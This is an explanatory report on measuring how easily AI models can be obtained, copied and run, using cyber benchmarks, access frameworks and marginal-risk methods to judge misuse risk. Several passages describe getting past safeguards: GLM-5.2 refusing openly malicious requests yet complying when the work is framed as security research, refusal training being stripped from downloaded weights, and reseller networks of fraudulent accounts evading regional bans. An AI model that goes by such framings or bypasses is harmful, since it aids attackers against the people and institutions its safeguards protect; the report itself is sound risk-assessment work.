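# Deployability metrics for AI models: measuring how easily a model can be obtained, copied and run, and what that says about proliferation and misuse

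## What deployability is and why it might warn of misuse

Deployability is how easily people outside a developer's control can obtain an artificial intelligence (AI) model, run it and use it at scale. It interests people who study misuse because nobody supervises a model that strangers can run on their own machines. File sizes, hardware prices, licence terms and download counts all help to gauge it, but no standard index combines them.

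Two systems in use in late 2026 show why it would be hard to capture deployability in a single number. The Chinese company Z.ai published its model GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and anyone with an internet connection can download it, but few people can run it at home. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gave the minimum as 217 GB of memory and called the hardware hurdle brutal; an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB. OpenAI does not let the public download the models behind ChatGPT, yet 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to an OpenAI executive whom IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) quoted in November.

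### What it takes to run a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces an answer one token at a time. Each token takes an enormous number of multiplications, so most operators use graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. During inference, the weights have to sit in fast memory near the processor, so a cheap disk can store GLM-5.3 but is not enough to run it.

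The user of a hosted service does none of this. The host keeps the weights on its own machines, and the user sends text and receives answers through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer or its chosen hosts, so others can use it only through a hosted service. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the usual definition of an open-weight model, which is one whose weights are freely available for download. Most such models are not "open source" in the full sense, because their developers don't release the training data and code used to produce them.

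People can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting on one's own hardware, self-hosting, which also includes rented cloud machines, and external hosting, where another organisation runs the model and pays for the equipment. All three are possible with GLM-5.3. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, gives a two-line recipe for serving the model with vLLM, a free inference program, and links to a chat window that someone else hosts. The 217 GB requirement therefore stops people who want to run the model privately but hardly affects those who only want its answers. Many of those who want privacy could instead run Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model with 27 billion weights, which fits on one gaming graphics card.

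### Capability, release, adoption and access

Capability is what a model can do. In the table that Cornelißen reproduced, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in software, slightly above the closed models Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). That score doesn't depend on how many people own a machine big enough to run GLM-5.3.

Release is the developer's decision about which parts of a system to share, and with whom. There are options between sharing everything and sharing nothing. For instance, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses hardware locking, in which a model runs only on certified secure machines, though the special equipment may cost too much for smaller developers.

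Adoption is how many people use a model, and it depends on habit and advertising as well as on how easily people can obtain and run the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracks how often people use ChatGPT, for which tasks and in which regions. OpenAI can produce such figures because every request passes through its computers, but Z.ai could not do the same for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

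ChatGPT is enormously popular, but its models are not highly deployable in the sense used here, because users never hold or run them; OpenAI does, and it can stop running them. Users still have access, which they can misuse. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025), who heads global policy at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gave the example of the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025 after using ChatGPT to work on the plan. Solaiman attributed this to the easy interface rather than the model. The talk contrasted ChatGPT with Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta that many people find too expensive to work with.

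Solaiman and colleagues base a framework on that contrast. A component of an AI system is available once somebody has released it, but accessible only if people have what they need to use it. Their framework divides access along three axes.

**Resourcing** covers the hardware and money needed to host a model: processors, storage, electricity, the price per token and the cost of adapting the model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needed at least $200,000 of graphics processors at early-2025 prices. Someone using a hosted service may need almost no hardware or money. Over 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which leaves about a billion who do not.

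**Technical usability** covers what affects people's ability to operate the model: chat windows, APIs, software libraries, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), the user's skill, and the delay before an answer arrives. It also covers licences and rules on age and region.

**Utility** is how well the model's features suit a given group of users. The variables include the languages it handles, whether it accepts images, how much text it can take in and how recent its training data are. A model that writes well in a language with few speakers opens a market among them. It also helps attackers who work in that language, which few platform moderators may be able to read.

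None of the three axes includes overall performance, which Solaiman and colleagues deliberately treat as a separate, "non-access" consideration. That makes sense for comparing kinds of access, but it makes the axes less useful for assessing potential harm, because a weak model can score well on all of them.

*Beyond Release* uses "deployability" more narrowly, to mean whether a commercial entity can technically and legally deploy a system, which depends on licensing and other governance mechanisms. A strict licence can lower deployability in this sense while leaving it almost unchanged for misuse. For example, a bank's lawyers may well reject GLM-5.3 after reading Z.ai's custom licence, but a criminal will not seek legal approval. Because the term has no settled definition, comparing two published assessments requires first checking whose deployment each one covers.

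### Proliferation as an older worry

Proliferation is the spread of a model, or of an equal capability, to more actors. Some definitions also include misuse. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* defines proliferation as the rapid spread of advanced models through free access, leak or theft, "leading to both intentional and unintentional misuse". It is cleaner to define spread and misuse separately, because if spread counts as proliferation only when misuse follows, proliferation leads to misuse by definition, and an analyst can't test whether it does.

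The term "proliferation" comes from weapons control, and the analogy between weapons and AI models is imperfect. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI persuasion with a section on "the problem of proliferation", noted that a thief who steals a model's weights can copy them across the internet, whereas nobody can copy a stolen centrifuge or lump of uranium ore.

Later that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the "Proliferation Problem" as one of three reasons for regulating the most capable models. It argued that training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time and running one cost vastly less, so many more actors could afford to misuse such a model than to build one. The capability could spread when a developer published the weights, a rival reproduced the model, or somebody stole it, and it could eventually reach what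 the paper called "unregulable actors", such as criminals and hostile governments.

They supported this with five cases. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week others had posted them on several websites, against the terms. Stanford researchers spent under $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT, about three months after ChatGPT's release. A second large laboratory, DeepMind, took roughly seven months to surpass OpenAI's GPT-3. An open copy of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took two years. For StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, the time was given as "immediate" because its maker had published it openly.

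The cases show that AI capabilities have spread quickly more than once, but they do not establish a rate. A leak, an imitation and a rival's independent success are different events, each timed from a different starting point, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that the examples were not necessarily typical. Spread from one large company to another is also much less alarming than spread to everybody.

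Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, widened the idea. Regulators had relied on what Kembery called the "Big Compute" paradigm, the assumption that dangerous models need vast, expensive and visible data centres. Five developments threatened it, under the acronym SHADOW:

- Small models reach a given ability with far less computing, so more people can train and run them.
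- Hidden models escape regulators because they fall below a reporting threshold, because their makers report them badly, or because they sit in another jurisdiction.
- Augmented models gain abilities, or lose safeguards, through clever prompting or fine-tuning after training has finished.
- Decentralised processes draw computing power from scattered machines in place of one large provider.
- Open-weight models let people skip the cost of training altogether.

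Some of the five were further along than others. Akash, a marketplace for decentralised computing, offered 85 of the data-centre chips then in use, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Open-weight models, by contrast, already competed with closed ones.

Dysregulated proliferation is spread to users whom no developer, host or authority can see, limit or cut off. According to Kembery, authorities then lose sight of who has a capability, find rules harder to enforce, and cannot undo a release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers a developer has over a model it hosts. It can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that is downloaded. A hosted service that gains ten thousand customers also adds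 to proliferation, but this spread is not dysregulated because the host can still close their accounts.

### From access to harm, premise by premise

The case for treating deployability as a warning sign rests on a chain of five premises:

1. Some model has a capability that could do serious harm.
2. An actor can obtain that model, as weights or through a service.
3. The actor can afford to run it long enough, and at a large enough scale, for the capability to matter.
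4. No effective restriction stands in the way.
5. The actor intends harm.

Deployability covers obtaining the model, affording it and most of the question of restriction. It does not cover capability or intent.

Closed and open-weight models now perform so similarly on some dangerous subjects that the capability premise holds either for both or for neither. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model.

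Writers disagree most about affordability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens if developers get better results by using a hundred times more computing on each answer but no more on training. A thief or a downloader would then save the training cost but still face the running cost, which would be far larger at the scale of today's leading services. Open weights would become less useful and less dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) suggests the opposite. US export controls restrict many data-centre chips, but nobody restricts the chips in MacBooks, which suffice for many advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that falling inference costs speed up "the proliferation of unsupervised deployment".

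These positions conflict less than they seem to. The first concerns frontier models and rests on a hypothetical, while the others concern the smaller models that follow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, makes both points. It says that low running costs reduce the effort needed to cause harm, but that the risk from the largest open-weight models stays concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.ai has a commercial interest in the second claim, but the 217 GB minimum for its own model supports it, at least for people who run the model themselves.

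| | Closed model behind a service | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining it | An account; no weights | Free download, or a host | Free download, or a host |
| Affording it | Free or by subscription | At least 217 GB of memory, bought or rented, or a host's price | One gaming graphics card |
| Restrictions | The service can refuse, monitor and cut off | A licence; a host's rules where there is a host | A licence; a host's rules where there is a host |

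Restriction is harder to judge than the table suggests. Solaiman and colleagues note that even on a hosted service, fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards if the developer offers it as a feature. Open-weight models do have one restriction, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but that training is easy to remove, and users need not remove it themselves. Tse and colleagues sort users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and they point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An assessment based only on what the average user could do to a model will miss this.

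Intent decides how much any of it matters, and a sum with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a million people could obtain a dangerous model, 1% of them could afford to run it, half of those would meet no effective restriction, and one in 10,000 intends harm:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.5 people

If the hardware becomes cheap enough for 50% to afford, the number of potential misusers rises to 25, a fiftyfold increase that matches the rise in affordability. This assumes that intent is equally common among rich and poor. If the first 10,000 people instead include organised criminal groups, so that one in 1,000 of them intends harm, compared with one in 20,000 of the 490,000 newcomers, the number of potential misusers rises from 5 to about 17. That is little more than triple, for the same fiftyfold rise in deployability. Nobody has good figures for intent, so we don't know which case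 is closer to the truth.

Even a complete chain does not guarantee harm. Someone who wants to make a toxin still needs materials and equipment, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, and distribution limits the effect of disinformation.

If the last premise is false, the same chain of reasoning leads to benefits. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises needs the same things as an attacker: weights it can obtain, hardware it can afford, and no outside company watching. Researchers who study a model's internal workings also need the weights, because an API does not expose them. Tse and colleagues add that small firms can compete by building on a model they could never have trained, and security teams can run one on their own systems for defence. Greater deployability makes both these uses and misuse easier, and the measurement cannot separate them.

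### Four tests of a useful indicator

An indicator meant to warn of misuse should be measurable before the harm occurs, track harmful capability, and be hard for developers and users to game. Someone should also have checked it against what happened afterwards.

The computing power used to train a model was the first measure regulators settled on, and it shows that an indicator can be measured early yet track harm poorly. Kembery explains that it appealed to officials because they could count it before a model was finished. The European Union's AI Act still presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that models that run on local machines may fall below that line, even though their users can modify them and nobody oversees the use. As small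 models improve, the count tracks harmful capability less and less well. Developers can also avoid the paperwork by keeping training just under the threshold.

Deployability can be measured early. The size of a model's weights is fixed before anyone outside the developer has downloaded them, and the figure is most useful then because no one can recall the files later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. An assessment during those two weeks could still have changed the decision to release them.

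Deployability alone does not track harmful capability. The most deployable language model is probably a tiny one that runs on a phone and can barely write a paragraph. The measurement is meaningful only for a model that has already reached a specified level of a specified dangerous ability. Some parts of it are also easier to game than others. Memory requirements are hard to fake, but a developer can easily add a licence that forbids misuse, which makes the model look more restricted than it is.

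The comparison with outcomes is the hardest of the four because misuse is easier to record for closed models than for open ones. A hosted service can log a criminal's requests and trace them to an account. Once weights are public, according to Tse and colleagues, developers can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a particular misuse to its source. A simple count of known incidents will therefore tend to make closed models look the most misused, whether or not they are.

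## Choosing the capability, the user and the budget to measure against

Models that are about equally deployable can differ in how useful they are to someone who intends harm. A language model small enough to run on every phone may pose no threat, but image generators of that size have already been used to hurt people. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reported that people were using open-weight image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and that many well-known models of this kind could run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

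It is therefore better to start with a question that specifies a harm, an actor, a budget and a baseline than to ask how deployable GLM-5.3 is in general, because changing any of the four can change the answer. For example, could a criminal group with $20,000 and three months use GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers that lack the latest security update, and would it get much further than with other tools?

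### Three example models

GLM-5.3 is the large open-weight example, with 753 billion weights. GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI has newer models, but GPT-5.6 Sol is easy to compare with GLM-5.3 because both have published scores on many of the same tests.

The small example is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on 14 August 2026 to succeed Qwen 3.6 27B. It has the same number of weights, 27 billion, and a licence that allows free commercial use. According to 凤凰网's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), it runs on a home graphics card after quantisation. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy.

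Small models quickly become outdated. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) reported that a quantised copy fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The model scored 25 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 20 for Qwen3.8-27B, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026).

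### A harm and a test for it

"Cyberattack" is too broad a harm to test. It covers finding an unknown flaw in a program, turning a known flaw into a working attack (an exploit), and tricking an employee into revealing a password, all of which take different skills. Kapoor and colleagues complained that researchers often lump such threats together.

ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers the second job. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible achievements, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage achieved across all the flaws. The model gets credit for partial progress, so a score of 20% does not mean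 that it takes over the browser one time in five.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, used this test on GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, reports a score of 21.4%. Three closed American models scored much higher, with Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. An analyst who relied on the science test would have thought GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 equally useful to an attacker.

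Using a general benchmark to measure a model's capability for a specific harm is a common mistake, and the error can be large. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 88.3 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of general command-line work, compared with 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the table on Z.ai's download page. British and American government testers also evaluated Kimi K3 on exploit development for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on that test, while top US models averaged 76.2%.

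Two cyber tests can disagree as well:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (general command-line work) | 88.8 | 88.2 | 73.0 |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 83.6 | 84.5 | No score from developer |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 76.5 | 54.4 | No score from developer |

The title of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) fits the CyberGym row but not the row below it. ExploitBench is the better guide to the browser attack in the opening question, because the group would start from a flaw that someone else had already found and patched.

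These scores also show why hardware figures should be reported with a capability score. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. By Z.ai's own measurements, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months, while the model's size stayed the same.

Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the small model, published scores for coding, office work, science questions and reading images, but none for cyber or biological misuse. The general scores can't replace misuse scores, so the analyst has to find an independent test or run one to fill the blanks in the last column.

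Tests that developers have not seen are safer to use. If the answers to a public benchmark get into a model's training data, the score partly reflects memory. CAISI keeps one software test, PortBench, private partly for this reason. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model performed significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

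### One scale for many tests

A single test can barely distinguish models that score near its maximum. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Models released a year apart may also have no suitable test in common. CAISI addresses both problems with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams.

The method gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it, and the chance rises as ability pulls ahead. CAISI writes this as p = σ(θ − δ), where p is the probability of success, θ the model's ability, δ the question's difficulty, and σ an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the units of CAISI's charts, the same formula is:

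probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

The abilities and difficulties are not known in advance, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. Questions that only the strongest models answer get high difficulty values, and models that answer many of these questions get high ability values. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link the tests together. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for its overall scale and fitted a separate scale for cyber tests.

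On either scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so ten times the odds is not ten times the probability. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). If the weaker model solves a harder task 1% of the time, the stronger one solves it about 9% of the time.

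CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, in February 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. The lag depends on which capability is compared, which is another reason to choose the capability before measuring the lag.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in a similar way. They compare the result to a chess player's Elo rating and admit that a single number oversimplifies what a model can do. Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it generally, which distorts the combined score. No point on such a scale marks where harm begins, so an analyst studying misuse has to choose one by looking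 at actual tasks. For the browser attack, it might be the ability to run the attacker's own code for at least a few of the 41 flaws.

### Users and budgets

Kapoor and colleagues advise naming the likely attackers and their resources at the outset, because a lone hacker and a state agency use different methods. No standard set of profiles exists. The four in this table are illustrative, and so are the sums of money:

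| Actor | Money | Skill | Time | Likely way to use a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user | A $3,000 gaming PC | Can follow an online guide | Evenings for a few months | Qwen3.8-27B at home, or a hosted service |
| Small criminal group | $20,000 | One or two good programmers | Three months | GLM-5.3 on rented processors |
| Company | $1 million a year | A team of engineers | Years | GLM-5.3 on its own servers |
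| State | Few limits | Specialists in the harm itself | Years | Any of these, or its own model |

The user profile matters because benchmark scores depend partly on the tester's skill. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. A user who doesn't know the prompt will get worse results from the same model.

Skill also affects which jobs people give to a model. Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Georgi Gerganov, who had used Qwen 3.6 27B almost daily for about six weeks on either an Apple desktop or a PC with an RTX 5090, a top gaming card. Gerganov called it very capable for coding but used it for "small mundane tasks". The hardware matches the lone user's, but Gerganov maintains software for a living and can spot a bad answer at once, which a beginner with the same PC might not be able to do.

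The time limit can change a result as much as the spending limit does. ExploitGym, another test of exploiting flaws, has 869 tasks, and Z.ai ran it with limits of two hours and six hours per task. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks under the shorter limit and 130 under the longer one. Kimi K3 solved 36 and 70, so an attacker who let it run for up six hours per task would get almost twice as much from it as one who stopped it after two.

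Those hours are based on fast machines, because Z.ai adjusted the times to a speed of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3. A group whose rented processors run the model at a tenth of that speed would need about 20 hours to generate as many tokens as the test allowed in two, ignoring time the model spends waiting for other programs. With 30 targets and one machine, the work would take 25 days instead of two and a half.

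Some harms are limited more by skills and materials than by computing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have both the skills and the access to materials that a biological attack requires. A profile for biological misuse therefore needs a column for laboratory access. Without it, a count of people who can run the model will greatly exaggerate the number who could carry out an attack.

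### Testing the version that people run

Developers usually publish scores for the original 16-bit weights. The lone user can't fit those on a gaming card and will run a quantised copy. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* mentions a version with 1 bit. FriendliAI, which distributes a quantised copy of Qwen3.8-27B, warns that the scores on Qwen's page come from the original, not the copy. For another version, FriendliAI checked only that the output was coherent and ran no benchmark against the original. An analyst who pairs the 16-bit model's score with the hardware needs of a much smaller copy is combining figures from two different models.

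CAISI avoided this by testing GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, which seems to be the version Z.ai offers to users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that quantisation had not noticeably damaged the model. CAISI's results therefore apply to a company or criminal group that runs the 8-bit version, but may not apply to anyone who compresses the model further.

Filters cause a similar mismatch. A hosted service can add separate programs that check each request and answer but don't come with downloaded weights, so a test run through the service may understate what a private copy will do. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without added filters.

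Whether to test a closed model with its filters on or off depends on the actor being assessed. Leaving them on shows what an ordinary customer can get, while turning them off comes closer to showing what someone could get by defeating the filters or stealing the weights. CAISI turned the filters off to measure the American models' capabilities and on to measure their safeguards, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

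GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it that had a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It still refused most when CAISI used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, and these often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly criminal framing. The safeguards would therefore hardly hinder a criminal who describes the work as ordinary security research. The lack of refusals also suggests that GLM-5.2 scored low on ExploitBench because of limited ability.

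GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would also score badly. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack the model by hiding instructions in its user's emails or documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked. Resistance to these attacks protects users from outsiders but doesn't stop users from misusing the model themselves.

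All of these figures understate how easily people could misuse a private copy, because CAISI left the models' refusal training in place and anyone who holds the weights can remove it.

### What the model adds to existing tools

A capable, cheap and unfiltered model may still change little if attackers could already do the same thing. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it:

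1. Name the threat, the likely actors and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two harms and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed odd inputs to other software until something breaks, and defenders could use open-weight models to find and fix flaws. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used such models for this purpose. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images. Making these in Photoshop takes practice, whereas a model fine-tuned on one person's photographs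 lets a beginner produce them. Defences were also weak, and there were already real victims.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is too old to apply to GLM-5.3, whose release Z.ai delayed because of the model's cyber ability. The method is still useful. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still describes the risk that open-weight models add over closed ones as unclear.

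Leaving out the baseline can reverse a finding, as early experiments on biological weapons showed. Peppin and colleagues describe a study in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found on the internet. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, then randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI got the same result with 100 people. These experiments had small samples and used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

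The analyst must also decide which "existing tools" to count. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. It first estimates each step of an attack without language models, from historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimates what the models add.

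The post-AI baseline helps show whether withholding a model would achieve anything. If GLM-5.3 can do no more than a model that people have already downloaded, withholding it would achieve little. The objection to this baseline is that small gains in capability can add up unnoticed, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Suppose there are 100 serious attacks a year, and regulators block any model that would raise the current number by more than 10%. Ten models come out one after another, and each raises the number by 5%. All ten pass, and the number reaches 163 a year. If regulators had compared the total with the original 100 each time, they would have blocked the second model, which brings it to 110.25.

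Competition can make this worse. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their precautions if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Each company can then use another's model as its baseline, so the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

Reporting both baselines avoids most of the trouble, since readers can see both what a single release changes and how far the total has moved. Analysts should report these changes as absolute amounts rather than percentages. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Analysts also need to repeat the comparison after release, because users can fine-tune an open-weight model to be more dangerous than the version tested. Tse and colleagues recommend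 deciding in advance what will trigger a new evaluation.

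## Recording how a model can be obtained, copied and withdrawn

A small criminal group that wants to use GLM-5.3 can open an account with Z.ai, pay another company that hosts the model, or download the weights and rent processors. Z.ai can cut the group off only if the group uses a Z.ai account. Once an analyst has chosen a capability and an actor to assess, they therefore need to list every way that actor could get access to the model, and who could block each one.

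### Six levels of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted generative AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels instead of calling them simply open or closed:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
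| Hosted | A chat window or web page | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from a community of over 1,000 researchers |

The second level, staged release, describes a schedule, so on any given day a model at that level also sits at one of the others. Models also move between levels, so an entry is of little use without a date. GPT-2, once in staged release, has long been downloadable, and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from hosted to API access after seven months.

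Solaiman treats gating, or admitting only approved people, as a separate choice for hosted, API or downloadable models. On a hosted service, the developer can withdraw an approved person's access. Gating a download is much weaker, because any approved person can send the files to somebody else. Solaiman still considers it worthwhile because it makes sharing somewhat harder.

The levels are a poor guide to how powerful a model is. In Solaiman's data, language models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly towards the open end and stronger ones mostly towards the closed end, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and anyone can download it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators were about 400 times larger than others, but all ten would get the same code.

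One model can also have several codes at once. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with guardrails that pass requests about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those guardrails, and only vetted organisations may use it. Giving the pair one code would either exaggerate what the public can do with Fable 5 or understate what the vetted organisations can do with Mythos 5. It is safer to use a separate line for each way of reaching a model.

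### Licence, identity, region and hosts

Entries for the licence, identity checks, regional limits and the number of independent hosts also help to describe access. For each of the first three, the analyst should record the rule and any evidence that people get around it.

GLM-5.3's licence is close to the MIT licence, a short, very permissive licence that many software projects use. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, by the Italian IT firm noze (2026), describes the one added condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition does not cover finished products with the model built in, or firms that only relay requests to another host.

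This condition matters for misuse only through its effect on hosts. It applies to the largest cloud companies, which can best afford to check customers and investigate abuse, and exempts small hosts. If the largest companies decide that the review is not worth the effort, more of the use could move to companies with fewer checks, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

A licence that bans misuse may not prevent it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. They conclude that technical access to the weights matters more than the legal terms.

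"Account required" is too vague an entry for identity checks, because an email address, a payment card and a verified organisation are very different requirements. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. People who download GLM-5.3 face no such check.

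**Regional limits.** Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Resellers get around the rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned. By contrast, Z.ai promised "no regional limits" on the download page for GLM-5.2, as quoted by SemiAnalysis.

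An **independent host** can keep serving a model even if the developer objects. A cloud company that offers a closed model under contract does not count, because the developer can end the contract. Hosts may offer a reduced version of a model. Featherless, for example, limits GLM-5.3 to about 32,000 tokens at a time, while Z.ai's own version accepts up to a million. That could make a long hacking task much harder on Featherless, so a benchmark score from Z.ai's version may not apply there.

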